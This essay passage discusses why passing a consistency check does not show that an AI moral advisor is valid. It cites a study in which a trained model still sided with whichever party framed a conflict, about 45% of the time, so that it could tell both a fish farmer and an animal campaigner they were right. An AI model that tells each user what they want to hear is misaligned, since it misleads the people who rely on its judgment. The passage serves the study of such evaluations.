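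Passing one consistency check doesn't mean that a system would pass another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. The training reduced how often reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in difficult cases, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the researchers presented conflicts from each person's side in turn, the model supported whoever was telling the story about as often as before (45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after). A system like this could tell a fish farmer and an animal campaigner that each was right. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced the first problem to 2.1% and the second to 26.8%.

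The citizens' clerk could give the advocate the question about a minute of equal pain in 20 wordings, some from a fish farmer and some from a campaigner, with the trout first in half of them. The clerk could also ask separately whether the trout's pain matters less and whether it matters at least as much. Answering yes to both would be a contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite statements to find errors that two models share, without an answer key. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they both accept the true one as well. Checking for contradictions reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because models that accept the false statement and reject the true one are as consistent as models that answer correctly.

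A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. If the advocate's verdict on the trout depends on who is asking, the citizens have good reason to ignore it. If the verdict never changes, they learn only that the system is consistent, because it would pass every one of these checks whether it always answered that the trout's pain matters less or that it matters just as much.
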